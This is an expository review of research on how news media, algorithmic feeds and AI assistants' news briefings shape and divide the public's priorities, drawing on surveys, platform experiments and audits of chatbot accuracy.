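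Wagner extended the series to 2020 with Gallup data and found that diversity was still generally rising. In 1972, about 28% of Americans named defense, the top category. In 2019, the top category was the way government operates, with 15.6%. A comparison of two single years is weak evidence, especially since the Vietnam War probably led many people to name defense in 1972.

The longer history compiled by Cavari and Freedman raises the same difficulty. In the first two decades after the Second World War, most Americans named foreign affairs. The economy took over in the 1970s, and foreign affairs returned under President Reagan. Social welfare gained ground from the 1980s, crime and health in the 1990s, and immigration about a decade later. Some of the early consensus may thus have come from the Cold War, which no longer held people's attention by the time most homes had cable. Major events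 could still focus public concern, briefly after the September 11 attacks and for longer after the 2008 financial crisis. But even after 2008, many Americans still named welfare, crime, health care or immigration.

Researchers have proposed several causes for the rise in diversity. McCombs and Zhu pointed to rising education. Edy and Meirick found that diversity rose along with the number of media sources, and an earlier study by Steven Chaffee and Donna Wilson (1977) had found more diverse concerns in communities with more newspapers. Those communities may simply have been larger and more varied. National figures have a similar weakness. They give only one observation per year, and education, the number of channels and party conflict all increased over the period. Wagner points out that such correlations cannot identify the cause.

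Yue Tan and David Weaver (2013) followed the trend to 2004 and found that long-established news media had not begun covering a more diverse set of issues. If the news stayed about as varied while the public's answers spread out, the likelier explanations are that people stopped following the news, chose selectively within it, or turned to newer sources.

But leaving the news could also narrow the national agenda. Meirick and Edy (2019) argue in *Consensus without focus* that news can broaden the shared agenda by making people worry about problems outside their own experience. Without news about distant wars or pollution, people might name only prices and jobs. A high diversity score can therefore come from a well-informed public that worries about many things as well as from a divided one.

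### An experiment on choosing the news

Wagner tried to isolate the effect of choice with an online experiment on 433 Americans in February 2021. One group saw ten Associated Press stories, each on a different issue, in the style of Google News, and picked the one they most wanted to read. A second group saw only one story, about immigration, to imitate the lack of choice in the broadcast era. A control group saw no news. Everyone then rated the importance of 15 issues, and Wagner counted how many each person rated somewhat or very high.

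Participants who could choose rated an average of 10.45 issues highly, compared with 9.66 for those who could not and 10.27 for the control group. A difference this large between the first two groups would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Wagner concluded that choice makes the public agenda more diverse, and that the control group resembled the choosers because Americans already have so much choice.

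The measure doesn't support the first conclusion very well, because it counts how many issues each person considers important, not whether people consider the same ones important. If people in each group had picked their important issues at random from the 15, two choosers would have shared more issues (about 7.3, or 10.45² divided by 15) than two people in the other group (about 6.2). The choosers also saw headlines on ten issues before choosing one, and the headlines alone may have reminded them of more problems. To show that choice makes people's priorities less alike, an experiment would have to compare the issues on different people's lists, and preferably offer choices over weeks.

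### The dispute over minimal effects

In *A New Era of Minimal Effects?* (2008), W. Lance Bennett and Shanto Iyengar, who had run the New Haven experiments with edited newscasts, argued that the media might be losing much of their measurable influence on the public because cable and the internet had given people far more news to choose from. They expected people with little interest in news to stop seeing it by accident. They expected those who followed it to pick sources that suited their politics, especially in the United States, where partisan channels were available.

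Choice also makes influence harder to detect. If people who already worry about immigration choose a channel that covers it heavily, its viewers will name immigration more often than others do, even if the channel hasn't changed anyone's mind. Bennett and Iyengar expected persuasion to weaken most, but they expected agenda setting to weaken too. They approvingly quoted Chaffee and Miriam Metzger's prediction that researchers would come to ask which issues people tell the media they want to think about.

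R. Lance Holbert and two colleagues replied in 2010 that a full range of media effects was still likely. People who choose their news can still be influenced by what they find in it. Toshio Takeshita had already questioned whether more outlets meant more varied news, since most internet users visited only a few news sites, which often belonged to the largest traditional media.

Shehata and Strömbäck examined the dispute during Sweden's 2010 election campaign. Sweden had plenty of online news but no partisan television channels, and its public broadcaster and main commercial channel both carried news in prime time. They interviewed the same people in August and again just after the September election. In one panel, 1,612 people rated a list of issues from 1 to 7. In a second panel, 982 people named the most important issue in their own words. The researchers also coded 1,158 political stories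 from the last three weeks of the campaign in seven leading newspapers and television newscasts.

To estimate each person's exposure to an issue, they multiplied how often the person used each outlet by the share of that outlet's stories that were about the issue, then added up the results. They then tested whether people with more exposure to an issue had raised their rating of it by September, controlling for their August rating, political interest, left–right position, age, sex, education and income. This partly addresses Bennett and Iyengar's problem, since people who already cared about an issue in August don't count as influenced merely for still caring in September.

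Exposure had a significant effect for four of the eight issues tested: health insurance, immigration, education and the environment. The effects were modest. For immigration, someone who used all seven outlets every day would end up an estimated 0.4 points higher on the seven-point scale than someone who used none, and a daily user of just one outlet about 0.06 points higher. Unemployment received the most coverage but showed no effect, perhaps because it had dominated Swedish politics for years and was so familiar that a few more weeks of stories made no difference.

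An issue can apparently gain public attention without equal coverage in every outlet. The share of people naming health insurance as the most important issue rose from 1.1% to 4.2%, although coverage was very uneven across the seven outlets and one tabloid gave it by far the most prominence. The share naming taxes, which received little coverage, fell from 9.5% to 3.4%.

Exposure to coverage influenced people's priorities beyond the effect of their political leanings. Shehata and Strömbäck found that left–right position mattered mainly for issues low on the media's agenda. Voters on the right came to care more about taxes and crime, and voters on the left more about health care. However, voters on the left also raised their ratings of health insurance, which was the second most covered issue.

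The effect of traditional news was weaker among people who used several news sites. For health insurance, immigration and education, it disappeared among those who regularly used more than two. Shehata and Strömbäck suggest that these people met a more varied set of issues online. However, the sites in the survey belonged to newspapers, including all four national papers whose print coverage the researchers had analyzed. Heavy users of these sites may have received much the same agenda online, in which case their print and television habits would be a poor measure of their total exposure. They were also more interested in politics and more likely to have a degree, so they may have been harder to influence.

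The panel disproves the claim that by 2010 traditional news no longer had the power to set public priorities anywhere. It cannot show how much that power had weakened since the 1970s, because no one had run the same test then. Its participants came from a pool that only about 5% of those invited had agreed to join, and few other countries had public television with such a broad audience.

### Party conflict as a rival explanation

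Priorities can also diverge because political parties talk about different problems. *Partisans without Constraint* (Baldassarri and Gelman 2008) used American election surveys from 1972 to 2004, a period when cable also spread, and found that people's opinions on issues had become more closely tied to the party they identified with. Opinions are not priorities, but someone who takes opinions from a party may also learn from it which problems to worry about, whatever channel carries the message.

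By the mid-2010s, American partisans differed on some priorities and agreed on others. Brookings (2015) analyzed a Pew Research Center survey in which Democrats cared much more about global warming and the needs of the poor, and Republicans cared much more about the military and moral breakdown. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents all supported some other top priorities. A study summarized in GDELT Project's *Public "agendamelding" In The United States* compared Gallup surveys with online news from 2015 to 2020 and also found that audiences of different ideologies had similar agendas. But the study covered only the five most popular issues, which favors agreement because people are most likely to differ over problems that only one side names.

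Sweden offers a better view of when a split appeared. Every year since 1987, the SOM Institute at the University of Gothenburg has asked Swedes to name up to three important issues or problems in their own words. Martinsson (2023), in *Stora svängningar i den politiska dagordningen valåret 2022*, compared the answers of people on the left, in the center and on the right in four election years:

| Year | Top three on the left | Top three in the center | Top three on the right |
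|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Jobs, health care, education | Jobs, health care, education | Jobs, education, health care |
| 2014 | Education, health care, jobs | Education, health care, immigration | Education, immigration, health care |
| 2018 | Health care, education, immigration | Health care, education, immigration | Immigration, health care, education |
| 2022 | Health care, climate and energy, education | Crime, health care, climate and energy | Crime, health care, immigration |

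Martinsson dates the split to 2018, the first of these elections in which the groups had different top issues. He calls the refugee crisis of 2015 a watershed because the share of Swedes naming immigration jumped from 27% to 53% in a year. However, the groups' top-three lists did not diverge steadily. In 2014, the left still had jobs in its top three, while the other groups had immigration instead. In 2018, all three groups had the same top three issues in a different order, and in 2022, health care was the only issue on all three lists.

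In 2022, people's priorities differed far more by party than by age, income or place. Climate or energy was named by 72% of Green voters, compared with 20% of Christian Democrats. Across age groups, the figure ranged only from 25% to 34%. City and country dwellers ranked the top issues almost identically. If the web were the main cause of the split, one might expect younger people, who grew up with it, to differ more from older ones. This is only a rough test, and some of the gap between parties arises because people who worry about the climate choose to vote Green.

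The timing also fits party conflict better than a gradual effect of more channels. Swedes already had abundant online news in 2010, when left, center and right all put jobs first. The three groups stopped sharing a top issue only after the refugee crisis changed what the parties fought about. Martinsson's figures cover only four elections and don't record what each group read, so they can't establish whether online news then helped keep the groups apart. The refugee crisis shows that a major event can both unite and divide a public. It made immigration the most widely named problem in the country in 2015, but three years later immigration was the top issue on the right and only third on the left.

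## What algorithmic news feeds did to shared priorities

On cable and the early web, people chose among channels and sites, but editors still decided which stories led each one. News recommenders now do part of that job, using software to rank existing news items for each user. They run in the feeds of Facebook and X (formerly Twitter), in Google News and on many newspapers' own sites. Unlike two people watching the same newscast, two people who open the same app at the same moment can see different top stories.

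### How a recommender ranks the news

A recommender starts with a pool of candidate items, such as a newspaper's recent articles or, on a social network, posts from accounts the user follows and often from strangers. The software then estimates how likely the user is to click on, share or reply to each item, based on the user's past behavior, what similar users did, and the item's overall popularity. It combines these estimates into a score for each item, using weights the company has chosen, and sorts the items by score. A final re-ranking step can remove duplicates, limit the number of items from one source, or move up a story that editors consider essential.

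When a feed ranks stories by how likely each reader is to click, readers see different top stories on a quiet day but the same one after a dramatic event. Suppose an average reader has a 10% chance of clicking on today's election story and a 5% chance of clicking on a football report. A fan who clicks on football three times as often as the average reader has a 15% chance of clicking on the report, so the fan sees football first and most other people see the election first. The next day, a terrorist attack produces a story that 30% of readers, fans included, would click on, so it goes to the top for everyone.

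Each response then feeds into the next ranking. This feedback is biased because people can click only on what they see, and they click most on what is near the top. The fan's record will show more interest in football partly because the software put football first. A response also doesn't always mean approval. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026) suggests that Democrats on X often reply to posts that offend their values, and that the algorithm learns from those replies to show them more such posts. No experiment has tested that explanation yet.

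Recommenders could reduce what readers have in common by learning from each person's habits, or increase it by learning what is popular overall and showing everyone the same stories. Sharing adds to the second effect, since each person who shares a story makes it visible to more people, who may share it too.

### The filter-bubble hypothesis

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned of a divided public in *Republic.com* (2001), before social media existed. He borrowed the phrase "Daily Me" from the technologist Nicholas Negroponte to describe a newspaper that each reader designs personally. He feared that people who read only what they had picked in advance would no longer come across unexpected subjects, and that a large country would lose shared experiences its citizens could talk about.

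In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the activist Eli Pariser shifted the blame from readers to software, which filters the news without readers asking it to. In his best-known example, from the spring of 2010, he asked two friends with similar backgrounds and politics to search Google for "BP" while oil from the company's Deepwater Horizon well was pouring into the Gulf of Mexico. One saw news about the spill, and the other saw information for investors.

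The hypothesis is that software shows people different things and that they come to think differently as a result. Pariser's example concerns only the first claim, and two searches are very little evidence even for that.

Mario Haim and colleagues in Germany tested the first part on Google News, using a small number of artificial accounts with different interests. They tested both explicit personalization, in which users state their preferences, and implicit personalization, in which Google infers them from behavior. They found no support for the hypothesis, apart from small effects of implicit personalization on the variety of content. However, Google News gave some outlets far more space than it gave others with large audiences. A bias like that affects all users in the same direction, so it may change what they think is important without dividing them.

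Later audits of social media found larger differences. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 experiments with automated accounts first trained on either Democratic or Republican videos. Over 27 weeks, TikTok's "For You" feed, which gives users little control, recommended systematically different partisan content to the two groups. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2025) found that during the 2022 midterm elections, Twitter's algorithmic timeline showed accounts a different amount of election content than a chronological timeline did.

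These audits establish that feeds can differ, but feeds with different partisan content may still cover the same issues. A Democratic and a Republican account might both get videos about immigration from opposite sides, and their owners would then disagree about the same problem. Automated accounts also don't get news from friends, television or newspapers, so an audit can't show what a person ends up thinking is important.

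### Whether people who rely on feeds name different issues

Moeller, Trilling and colleagues (2016), in *Shrinking core?*, surveyed 1,556 Dutch adults in October and November 2015. They asked each person to name the most important news event of the past week and ranked the answers by how many people gave them over a three-day window. They then checked whether each person had named the top event or one from the "long tail", defined as fifth place or lower. They measured personalized news use as the percentage of online news that people said they got through Facebook, which averaged 19%.

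Moeller and colleagues expected heavy Facebook users to name both more top events and more obscure ones. Sharing would make a few stories known to almost everyone, and personalization would bring minor stories to the people who cared about them. Only the second prediction fitted the correlations:

| Source of news | Naming the top event | Naming a long-tail event |
|---|---|---|
| Share of online news from Facebook | –.10 | +.07 |
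| Television news | +.15 | –.13 |
| Newspapers | +.06 | –.05 |
| News websites | –.04 | +.04 |

The correlations are all weak, and those for news websites are statistically indistinguishable from zero. When Moeller and colleagues controlled for age, gender and education, the link with Facebook was no longer significant either. Younger people and more educated people were less likely to name the top event, and both groups got more of their news through Facebook. Being 30 years older almost doubled the odds of naming the top event.

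This is evidence against a large effect of Facebook, but it does not rule out a moderate one. Within the survey's margin of error, someone who gets half of their online news through Facebook could have odds of naming the top event anywhere from about 40% lower to a third higher than someone of the same age and education who gets none. Agreement was also more likely because Europe's refugee crisis was at its height at the time, and 69% of respondents named the top event.

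*Common Core in Danger?* reports a closer test, because the 356 Germans who kept a diary for the study for two weeks in 2016 also recorded where they had learned about each issue. A person's issue horizon is the range of issues they consider important. Relying on social media made people's horizons neither more nor less compatible with those of others. Among people with more extreme political views, those who relied more on news media had horizons more compatible with other people's.

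The greater danger for these people may be what they stop following when they turn to a feed, rather than what the feed shows them. Someone with extreme views who also watches the evening news still hears about the issues that concern everyone else. But people who have lost interest in mainstream concerns may also give up mainstream news, and researchers can't use a diary to distinguish that from an effect of the news itself.

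### Experiments that changed people's feeds

A newspaper can avoid this problem by assigning readers to a recommender at random. *Algorithmic agenda-setting* (Einarsson, Helles and Lomborg, 2024) reports such an experiment on a Danish tabloid's site during the 2022 general election. The site gave personalized recommendations to 63,721 readers and withheld them from a control group of 16,051. The recommender shifted what readers saw toward softer news and reduced the variety of topics, politicians and issues. These effects were statistically significant but small.

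The ranking caused some of the change indirectly, through readers' behavior. According to Einarsson and colleagues, the recommendations changed people's habits on the site, and those habits affected which other stories they saw. The experiment measured exposure to news, so it doesn't show whether readers' priorities changed. It also covered only one outlet, and Danes who saw less about the election there could still hear about it on television.

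Jessica Feezell measured priorities directly in an experiment published as *Agenda-Setting through Social Media* (2018). Feezell randomly invited university students to join one of two Facebook groups. Over 75 days, each group added about 50 stories to its members' feeds. Both groups received stories about technology and science. One also received political news about immigration, climate change, Ukraine and local crime, while the other received nonpolitical stories instead.

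Behavioral Scientist's *What's True, and Fake, About the Facebook Effect*, which Feezell co-wrote, reports that among students who had not considered these issues important at the start, 43% of those in the political group later thought at least one was important, compared with 29% in the other group. The gap was wider among students with little interest in politics (46% to 24%), and there was no discernible effect among those with high interest.

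So a feed can restore some of the incidental exposure to news that Prior thought cable had taken away. A student who opens Facebook to see friends' photographs comes across a story about Ukraine. The students apparently did not need to learn much for their priorities to shift, since Feezell and Ortiz (2019), in *'I saw it on Facebook'*, found that such exposure did not increase factual knowledge. Feezell's experiment shows that news in a feed can set priorities, but every member of the political group received the same stories. A recommender that picked different stories for each student might have set different priorities.

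The way a feed's selection is labeled may matter too. In *Agenda Cueing Hypothesis in an Online News Aggregator*, Bryanov showed people a simulated news feed and varied who appeared to have chosen the stories. The feed had a stronger agenda-setting effect when the stories were labeled as an algorithm's "top stories" from mainstream media. Readers may take such a label as a sign of what matters to everyone.

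The largest experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election, when academics worked with the platforms' owner, Meta. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the algorithm's ranking with a newest-first feed for some users. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content, including more from untrustworthy sources. After three months, there was no significant change in their political knowledge, their polarization on issues or their feelings toward the other party.

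A second experiment removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds. Those users saw much less political news, clicked on partisan news less often and knew less about current events, but their political attitudes stayed the same. A third experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), cut the share of content from politically like-minded sources from 53.7% to 36.2%. None of eight measures of attitudes changed detectably among the 23,377 participants, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than about an eighth of a standard deviation.

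These results are weak evidence about agenda setting, though many people took them as proof that feed algorithms hardly matter. The studies mainly measured opinions, feelings and knowledge, not which problems people thought most important. Since Cohen, researchers have expected news to change priorities more than opinions. The order in which the studies appeared also calls for caution. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?* reports that Michael Wagner, whom the project had asked to observe its work, said Meta's researchers expected small effects from changing feeds and pushed to finish those papers early. The academic authors did, however, have the final say over the analysis and the text.

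An experiment on X did measure priorities, and it found an effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, working without X's cooperation, paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological. Participants then ranked policy areas by priority, and the researchers calculated the share of each person's priorities that were issues Republicans stress, such as inflation, immigration and crime.

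Among people who had used the chronological feed before, this share averaged 42.5% for those who switched to the algorithm and 37.8% for those who did not, a difference of 4.7 percentage points (uncertainty range 0.7 to 8.7). The switch did not change party identification or hostility toward the other party. Switching from the algorithm to the chronological feed had no detectable effect on priorities.

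Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed while the algorithm was on. It promoted conservative content and demoted posts from traditional news media, and users began to follow conservative activists, whose posts stayed in their feeds after the algorithm was turned off. If this is right, the Meta experiments may have found no effect because they turned the algorithm off after it had already changed whom people followed. But the two groups on X also differed from the start. The algorithmic feed was the default, and the 24% who had been using the chronological one may have responded differently because of those existing differences.

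The shift on X was in one direction, toward Republican issues. It is therefore evidence that a feed can set an agenda, but it would not by itself make users' priorities diverge from one another. It could still make their priorities diverge from those of people who don't use X.

### Why the effects were mostly smaller than feared

Popularity explains part of it. Most recommenders can't predict much about a new user or a minutes-old article, so they recommend what other people are reading. In the football fan example, football displaced the election story only if the fan's taste for football was more than twice as strong as the average reader's, and few people differ that much from the average on most subjects.

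Editors limit recommenders as well, and readers often choose articles that recommenders didn't suggest. *Recommended for you* (2022) found that most of Scandinavia's 19 national newspapers used recommenders but restricted them, partly to protect a shared sphere of news. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, studied six months of records from a mobile news app and separated what users said they wanted, what the app recommended and what they clicked on. Headline sections produced 65% of clicks. Among clicks by users who had a recommendation list that day, only 11.3% were on an article in the list. Guessing from what the app recommended most to other users would have been right 9.5% of the time, so personalization improved predictions only slightly.

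Users' stated interests were also an imperfect guide to their reading. The category a person clicked on most was among their stated interests in 77% of cases, but chance alone would have produced between 55% and 62%. The categories people said they wanted and the ones they read most had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.23.

People clicked on a narrower range of news than the app recommended. The largest category made up 37% of recommended items and 69% of clicks. Two clicks picked at random therefore had at least a 48% chance (0.69²) of being in the same category, compared with at least 14% for two recommended items. Readers' choices were narrow partly because they converged, so the narrowness alone isn't enough to show a filter bubble. A few heavy users may account for some of this convergence, and a news category is so broad that two people can read about different things within it.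 Park also found that much of the narrowing in individual users' clicks disappeared after adjusting for the fact that people click on far fewer articles than the app recommends. The records don't show whether anyone saw a recommendation before clicking, or read the article afterwards.

Most people also have other sources of news. Nyhan and colleagues report that only 6.7% of what the median American Facebook user saw in 2020 was news. That could still be about 18 news items a day, since the average member of their control group saw 267 items daily. But the same person may also watch television, listen to the radio and talk to coworkers, and each of these can supply a story that the feed left out.

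Finally, the Dutch and German studies took place during the refugee crisis, and the Meta experiments during a presidential election and a pandemic. Big events like these reach everyone. Gruszczynski found that rival television channels agreed most at such times, and a recommender that rewards popularity will tend to follow the same pattern. Researchers have good reasons to study elections and crises, but personalization has the least room to divide people's attention during them, and there is less evidence from quiet months.

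### What small average effects can hide

A small effect can matter if it is always in the same direction. Einarsson and colleagues warn that a recommender might give one type of politician slightly more exposure in every reader's feed, without readers noticing or editors intending it. A small effect can also matter when an issue is close to the level of public concern at which politicians respond. If 40% of adults use a feed that raises the share of them naming an issue by four percentage points, the national figure rises by 1.6 points. An issue named by 9% of the public would then reach 10.6%, passing Neuman's threshold of 10%.

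Averages can also hide changes in priorities. Suppose a feed makes half of its users more worried about immigration and less worried about the climate, and does the opposite to the other half. The share of users naming each issue stays the same, so an experiment comparing the averages of treated and control groups finds no effect, even though the two halves' priorities have diverged. To detect this, researchers would have to compare users with one another within each group. The Meta researchers did check whether effects differed between liberals and conservatives and among other subgroups, and found no differences, but they measured attitudes rather than priorities.

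A feed's effects on a whole society are harder still to test. About 231 million people in the United States used Facebook every month in late 2020, and the experiment on like-minded sources changed the feeds of about half its participants, or roughly one user in 20,000. Those users' friends kept posting what the ordinary algorithm rewarded, and newsrooms kept writing for it. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) points out that such experiments miss what economists call general equilibrium effects. Ranking changes which posts get attention and therefore what people choose to produce, and this affects what everyone sees, whichever feed they have. Participants had also used these platforms for years beforehand, and three months may be too short to undo the effects.

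Companies, by contrast, change their algorithms for everyone at once. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) documents a period when news became harder to find across the whole platform. Such a change could affect a country's priorities far more than the ones researchers made for small samples of volunteers, but it leaves no comparable group of users with the old feed. Researchers can only compare the public before and after, so, as in Chapel Hill, they can't rule out that events changed people's concerns at the same time.

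## How an AI assistant selects and summarizes the news

An AI assistant collects material from several sources, selects a few points and writes a new text in its own words. Two users can get summaries of the same story that include different points, and neither sees a list of what the assistant left out. A news recommender changes which stories people see first, but it leaves each article as its publisher wrote it, and anyone who keeps scrolling will pass other headlines.

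OpenAI launched ChatGPT Pulse, a daily briefing for some paying customers, in September 2025. According to Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Feature Offers Users a Personalized Daily Briefing* (2025), it sent each user five to ten cards a day, based on earlier chats. OpenAI retired Pulse in mid-2026 and directed users to scheduled tasks, standing instructions that ChatGPT carries out at set times. Tech Edition's *ChatGPT introduces a dedicated hub for scheduled tasks* reports that the new hub for these tasks was available to paying subscribers at launch. Gangwar's *Google finally brings Gemini Daily Brief to free users* (2026) reports that Google began gradually offering its equivalent, Gemini Daily Brief, for free in the United States on September 9, 2026.

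Neither product is mainly about news. Daily Brief draws largely on the user's own tasks and emails, and Pulse mixed news with items such as gardening tips and restaurant suggestions. Such a briefing can shrink the common core of news by taking up time people used to spend on a morning bulletin.

Suppose a nurse in Ohio has talked to an AI assistant about a kitchen renovation, a son's asthma and a half marathon, and gets a news briefing from it at eight every morning. Overnight, Congress passes a budget, and the story leads every newscast in the country. Whether the assistant mentions it to the nurse depends on a series of steps.

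### The request and the user's record

An AI assistant summarizes the news either when the user asks or on a schedule. Someone who asks how the budget affects hospital funding has already picked the subject and must have heard about the budget somewhere else. The assistant can then change what that person learns about the budget, but it didn't make them concerned about it. A scheduled briefing or a broad request such as "What's in the news today?" lets the assistant choose the subjects. Only these can bring up a problem the user wasn't already asking about, as a front page does.

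Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear above search results. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the *Digital News Report 2026*, notes that Google turns them off for certain news searches, particularly those about breaking or developing stories. Searchers see a row of publishers' articles instead. In Britain, searches for the latest on the Iran war produced articles, while searches for background to it could produce an overview. The restriction helps the common core in the first hours of a big story, because people see headlines that newsrooms wrote for everyone, but it doesn't help once they start asking what the story means.

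For a scheduled briefing, the assistant next consults what it has on the user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse* lists five signals behind the topics that Pulse suggested:

- memories of what the user had saved or mentioned
- reactions to earlier cards, such as a thumbs up or down
- direct requests for the next day's topics
- connected apps, such as Gmail and Google Calendar, if the user had turned them on
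- "News & trends"

The first four signals concern the individual user. Only "News & trends" could select the budget vote for its national importance, and OpenAI's description links even that signal partly to subjects the user had explored before. Without weights, we can't tell from the list how often a major national story reached people who had shown no interest in it.

Users had to turn memory on to get Pulse, and Google requires it for Daily Brief. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined ChatGPT's memory using chat histories donated by 80 regular users. ChatGPT had created 96% of the 2,050 memory entries without an explicit request from the user. The researchers detected requests by searching for words like "remember" and "save", so they may have missed some indirect ones. About half of the entries contained psychological information, such as a person's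 goals, beliefs or fears.

People mostly reveal these things while trying to get something else done. The nurse asked about inhalers to look after a child, but a briefing built on memory may treat the question as a request for asthma news. A recommender at least learns from how people respond to news. Under OpenAI's policy, ChatGPT also should not store short-lived facts, so its memory is a record of lasting concerns. That record won't include a war that began last night, so it gives the assistant no reason to mention the war just when a new issue could unite the public.

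Email and calendars further reduce what users' briefings have in common, because they supply items that no other user could share. A dentist's appointment takes up a place in the briefing just as a news story does.

### Searching for material

The assistant then searches the web, because its training ended before today's events. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy depends on this search. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they tested six chatbots with multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC stories in six languages, using 2,100 questions in all. The four best chatbots answered more than 90% correctly. Without web search, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. With search on, over 70% of errors came from finding the wrong source or no useful source. When chatbots found the right article, they almost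 always extracted the right answer.

A briefing is likely to depend on search even more, because the nurse's assistant has to decide what to search for, whereas Suzgun and colleagues told the chatbots which event to look for. If the assistant looks up only hospital staffing, asthma and running, it may miss the budget vote, however prominent it is elsewhere. If it also searches for the day's top stories, it will find the vote. A recommender doesn't face this problem, because it chooses from stories a newsroom has already supplied, including the lead story. The choice of assistant matters too, since Suzgun and colleagues found that different chatbots drew on different sets of sources for the same events.

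### Choosing and ordering a few items

When OpenAI retired Pulse, a member of the ChatGPT team, Justin Bleuel, shared an instruction that users could paste in to rebuild it as a scheduled task. It appears in *What has ChatGPT Pulse done to help you?*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, and it asks for four to six items in this order of priority:

1. next steps on the user's recent projects
2. deadlines, appointments, travel, bills and the like
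3. meaningful developments in topics the user follows
4. ideas or resources connected to the user's goals
5. one "adjacent discovery" that the user probably wouldn't have asked about

The summary has no place reserved for the day's main news. The assistant could still include the budget as a topic the nurse follows or as the discovery, and a language model may well judge that a terrorist attack is relevant to anyone. But it would have to infer that relevance from one user's record, whereas a recommender could use everyone else's clicks.

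Suppose the assistant gives the budget story only to the 30% of users whose interests it decides the story fits. If those users are scattered at random, two randomly chosen users will both get the story only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). Adding a line to the instruction that asks for the biggest national story every day would raise that to nearly 100%. Any user can add such a line. But Reuters Institute's *How audiences think about news personalisation in the AI era* (2025) notes that few people customize their news when they can, so most would probably keep the instruction they started with.

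The assistant is also instructed to put the user's own projects at the top, where a newspaper would put the main story for all readers, and to explain why each item is relevant to the user today. A nurse who reads that the budget was included because it affects hospital pay learns that it matters to nurses, but not that the whole country is talking about it.

Under the same instruction, the assistant should repeat an item only when something has meaningfully changed. This makes the briefing less tedious but works against issues that need months of coverage to reach the public agenda. A war would keep appearing because it produces new developments every day, while a housing shortage changes so slowly that it might appear once and then vanish. Newspapers have a milder version of this bias, since their editors also want something new to print.

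### What compression leaves out

The assistant now has to fit each subject into a few sentences. An 800-word article on the budget might cover the deficit, hospitals, fuel taxes and the senators who voted against their party. A 50-word summary can mention one or two of these, and the assistant can choose them to suit the reader. The nurse may read about hospitals and a truck driver about fuel taxes, so they learn about the same event but think about different problems. If a recommender had sent them both the article, they could have read about all four aspects.

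A large international audit of AI answers about the news suggests that important omissions are fairly common. For BBC/EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put a shared set of 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. (The EBU is the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters.) Their journalists rated 2,709 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of them:

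| Type of significant problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Sourcing, such as a claim that the cited page doesn't support | 31% |
| Accuracy, including misquotation | 20% |
| Too little context for a non-expert to understand the issue | 14% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% |

Missing context is the category closest to omission. Copilot had this problem in 23% of its answers and the other three in about 10%. The Swedish broadcaster SVT suggested that Copilot did worst because it wrote the shortest answers. A comparison of four products that differ in many ways can't prove this, but the result is consistent with compression being the cause.

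A summary can mislead by omission even when everything it says is true. ChatGPT reported that of 219 extreme weather events in 2024, climate change had intensified 25. According to the source, scientists had enough information to study only 29 of the 219 in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. Without the figure of 29, the share looks like 11% instead of 86%, and a reader could easily conclude that climate change is a minor problem. Copilot cited a Czech article about a radio debate on Chinese exports but gave only one of the two sides. It also described the effort to raise the sunken yacht *Bayesian* without mentioning that a diver's death had delayed the work.

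Nobody rated answers by human journalists in the same way, so the audit can't show whether a short radio bulletin would have omitted less. The raters worked for organizations whose material the assistants were using. They also told the assistants to use their own outlet's reporting where possible, which ordinary users seldom do and which probably affected the sourcing scores. The share of answers with too little context ranged from 4% to 24% among the broadcasters, perhaps partly because some judged more strictly than others.

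The assistants had been improving. In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in the first round, which used answers from December 2024, to 37% in the second. The share with too little context fell from 22% to 13%. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU was still citing the October 2025 results in July 2026.

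More recent tests suggest that outright falsehoods are becoming less of a problem than incomplete answers. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims. The test used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots 22 questions repeatedly over ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports reliable answers to many of them, but several chatbots presented rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

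Accuracy still depends on how people ask. Suzgun and colleagues found that scores dropped by an average of 16–17% when chatbots had to answer in their own words instead of picking from five options. Chatbots that got 88–96% of well-formed questions right got only 19–70% right when the question contained a subtle false detail, as it might if the user half-remembered a news story. Accuracy was also lower in Hindi (79%) than in the other languages (89–91%).

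Summaries can add emphasis as well as remove it. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) examined 15,499 one-sentence summaries that 27 language models wrote of BBC articles, and estimated how many were "framed", or pushed one interpretation of the event. In summarizing one article, a person wrote that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages. A model summarizing the same article wrote that a "growing scandal" had hit the country. In political news, about 53% of the human summaries were framed, and nearly all of the more capable models framed a larger share.

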